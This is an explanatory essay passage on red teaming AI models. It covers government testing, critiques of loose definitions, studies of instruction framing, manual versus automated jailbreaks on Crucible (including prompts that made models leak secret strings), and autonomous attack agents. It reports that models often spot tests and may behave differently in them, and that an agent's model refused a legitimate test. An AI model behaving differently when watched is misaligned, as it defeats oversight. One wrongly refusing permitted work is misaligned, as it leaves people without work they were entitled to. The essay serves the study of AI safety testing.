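Governments can also test over longer periods. OpenAI says it began working with the UK institute on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and that the work was not tied to a single launch. But governments generally need the developer's consent to get access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In 2025, Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had used their findings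 to change its defences. Testing after release can still uncover problems, but by then people are already using the model. In the United States, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for such tests, which is also voluntary.

Recent models often identify a situation as a likely test, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. This is a further difficulty for both benchmarks and red teaming.

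### What changed between the simulations and the AI labs

Current red teaming of AI systems follows much the same loop as computational red teaming, and its automated part is computational red teaming by a broad definition. The table compares current practice with the simulation studies of war games and air traffic.

| | Simulation studies | Current red teaming of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the target | Analysts write a simplified version of blue and can read every rule in it | Testers attack the real model, usually through its ordinary inputs |
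| Adaptation | Red adapts over thousands of runs, and blue sometimes does too | People and red models respond to each reply, and developers may update blue between rounds |
| Repair | Analysts suggest changes and seldom test them | The developer changes the model or its safeguards and often retests them |
| Repeatability | Anyone with the simulation and its settings can run the search again | A repeat needs the same model version, instructions and attacks, which the developer may have withdrawn or kept private |

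Attacking the real system removes the risk that a weakness is an artefact of a simulator, but red knows less about blue. In the patrol-boat study, a planner could trace a successful raid to the rule that a boat chases whatever it sees. A language model has no list of such rules, so red has to infer a weakness from its replies.

Developers now do some of the joint adaptation that coevolution was meant to provide. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in web pages and other outside content, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2.

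The developer can also repair blue much more easily than a defence analyst could, because it can retrain a model in weeks, whereas a navy cannot quickly buy faster boats. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without follow-up repairs performative, and they expect the work to continue after release because threats and users change.

Repeatability has probably declined the most in current red teaming of AI systems. Developers retire old models, and they withhold details of attacks because publishing them could help criminals. A researcher who reads about a jailbreak from 2024 may be unable to test it on the model it worked on.

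### Is it too loosely defined to assure safety?

A 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, mentioned red teaming eight times and described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that the practice was much too loose for the order to rely on. They reviewed 104 research papers and six public exercises, on models from OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, which risks it should cover or what the testers should report.

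This looseness affected the results. Crowdworkers and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept attacking the same weak area because it quickly produced harmful replies, so harder areas could go untested. Two of the developers, by contrast, reported six or seven months of testing before release. Readers told only that a company "red teamed" its model can't tell which kind of exercise took place.

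Public information about the outcomes was also limited. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but the public saw specific examples from only three, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. None of the exercises led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues suggest one reason is that a company's own team may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while an outside team usually lacks the power to block one. They conclude that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

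The same study offers some of the best defences of red teaming. In all six exercises, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Loose instructions can also be useful, because precise ones may steer testers towards problems the developer already expects. The study also cites an older view from computer security that red teaming is not an audit, and that treating it as one could make people less willing to share what they find. These points support red teaming as a way to find faults, but the main criticism remains, because a method that is not an audit can't certify a model as safe.

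A developer that fixes a fault before release has no reason to cancel the release, so the fact that no model was withheld is weaker evidence than it seems. Without a record of the repairs, though, nobody outside the company can tell a fixed fault from an ignored one. The most practical part of the study may therefore be its list of questions for testers, including which version they tested, which safeguards were active, what resources they had and who is responsible for repairs. Comments to the US standards agency, NIST, from companies, academics and civil society groups supported the call for clearer definitions, and even firms with experience of red teaming asked for concrete guidance.

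Some of this has improved since 2024. SecureBio's report states the versions, the safeguards, the dates, the main fault and the developer's response. But the definition of red teaming is still loose. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, sensibly advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing, score the request and the reply separately, and count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Its main result, though, is a set of failure rates on 1,849 prompts. The leading model with publicly available weights produced a violation 44% of the time, and every closed model from the leading companies stayed below 16%. The paper calls this red teaming, but comparing models by their average failure on a set of prompts is benchmark testing.

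#### How much the instructions matter

Two years after the critique, some of the same researchers measured one source of the variation, the instructions given to red teamers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. They then had a language model rewrite five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same red model wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers ran every attack against five target models, for a total of 22,500 runs.

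A judge model scored the replies. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded slightly less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). These comparisons are uncertain because they are based on only five original sets of instructions, which also differ in other ways.

The evidence on how detailed the instructions should be is stronger, because the researchers varied this deliberately. GLM-5.2, the largest target, gave harmful replies to 13.9% of attacks when the instructions covered physical harm broadly, but only about 5% when they specified a narrower harm such as loss of life. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best across the five models, so the best level of detail depends on the risk.

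The choice of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for the choice of target model. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the red team's instructions as much as the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that results can't be interpreted without those instructions, and that an exercise can't certify that a model is free of harms nobody asked the red team to look for. People write the instructions, so human choices influence the result even when a program does all the attacking.

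### People against automation

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges over 400 days from February 2024. The data come from Crucible, a free site where the security company Dreadnode sets challenges. In most of them, the user tries to make a protected language model reveal a secret string of characters. Users could type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them.

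Visitors didn't report whether they had worked manually or used automation, so the researchers inferred it from the records. They treated a session with more than 1,000 messages as automated, for instance, and one with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models helped sort the less obvious sessions. The study then compared people's success on each challenge, counting all of one person's attempts at a challenge as a single case.

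| Approach | Cases | Share that solved the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (the two rows above combined) | 347 | 69.5% |

The study reports a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones, but more than half of the cases it classes as automated also included manual work. It gives 5.2% as both the share of users who used automation and the share of attacks that used it. The counts match neither description, because the 347 automated cases are 5.2% of all cases.

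Two examples show how automated and manual red teaming differ. In one challenge, a program tried to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table called "concessions". It succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up, with a message that misspelled the name as "confessions". In another challenge, a person succeeded in 12 attempts by asking the model for a riddle about a string beginning with "g" and telling it to write only the answer, which was the secret.

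The comparison has a serious limit, because people chose their own approach. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about security than the average visitor and is more determined to win. The median visitor made only 18 attempts, and a casual visitor who soon gave up counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so persistence could explain much of the gap. Another bias favours manual attacks. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in minutes, so automation is more common on the harder ones. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but the same bias makes these times hard to compare.

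Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, which suggests that the overall difference doesn't come only from the mix of puzzles. For some challenges, though, the automated result comes from only one or two people. A fairer experiment would randomly assign people of similar skill to work with or without a program, and give both groups the same amount of time. It would still compare people with tools to people without them, because a person devised each attack program on Crucible.

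*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that worked alone. The models received the same starting material as human visitors to Crucible and had up to 100 steps to solve each of 70 challenges. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges (61%) in at least one of ten runs, and succeeded in 46.9% of all its runs. Even the best models succeeded less than 26% of the time at breaking into the surrounding system or at reconstructing information from inside a model. The models were much faster than people, more than 5,000 times faster on some hard challenges. The Crucible study counted people's time from their first attempt to their success, including any breaks. If *AIRTBench* did the same, the human times could include nights and weekends, and the models' speed advantage may be inflated.

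Skilled people still had an advantage against strong defences in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a contest with $20,000 in prizes in which human competitors beat all 40 challenges, and concludes that people generally outperform automated attacks. However, a contest counts a defence as beaten if any competitor succeeds, so it measures the best result from the whole group. For a fair comparison, an automated method would need a comparable number of varied attempts.

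Newer agents save even more labour. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent from Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, chooses the attacks, runs them and scores the results. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of 85%. Llama Scout, released in April 2025, is a fairly easy target. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert testers, and one of its developers says that experts are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering and attacks with little precedent.

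### Can red teaming run without people?

In *Computational Red Teaming*, Abbass holds that red teaming exercises cannot be fully automated. Abbass's description of an exercise helps explain why. The target can be an organisation's plans, basic ideas or culture as well as its equipment. The organisers have to settle ethical questions, beginning with the budget, and consider whether participants might later misuse the skills they learn. They may also need to change the scope once red and blue begin to interact. Suppose a bank asks a red team to test its payment software, and the team discovers that staff routinely share passwords. Someone must decide whether to pursue this, whom to tell and how to protect the staff. A search program needs a target, a set of permitted moves and a score before it can start, and in this case people would still have to agree on all three.

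Recent agents provide the best counterargument to this, because they now do work that once seemed to need human judgement. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines 12 popular open-source agents for attacking computer systems, all designed to work without supervision. The strongest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The designers planned and reviewed its security and deliberately left no way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in by a route the designers had not intended, whereas red in the early military searches could only combine moves that the analysts had listed.

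This reply is convincing for the attack itself, but much less so for the rest of the exercise. The institute still chose the target, defined success and decided to disable the models' safeguards. In commercial tests with Dreadnode's agent, people still have to decide which of several hundred findings are real, which to fix and which to accept as known risks. The agent's underlying model sometimes refused to help with a legitimate test because it classified the operator's goal as harmful. Google advises automating one part of a manual exercise at a time, such as reconnaissance.

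People still have to do some of the unpleasant work when red teaming is automated. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to check what their attacks had produced. An agent could do more of the reading and recommend which faults to repair first, but the organisation would still be responsible if it accepted a risk and someone was hurt.
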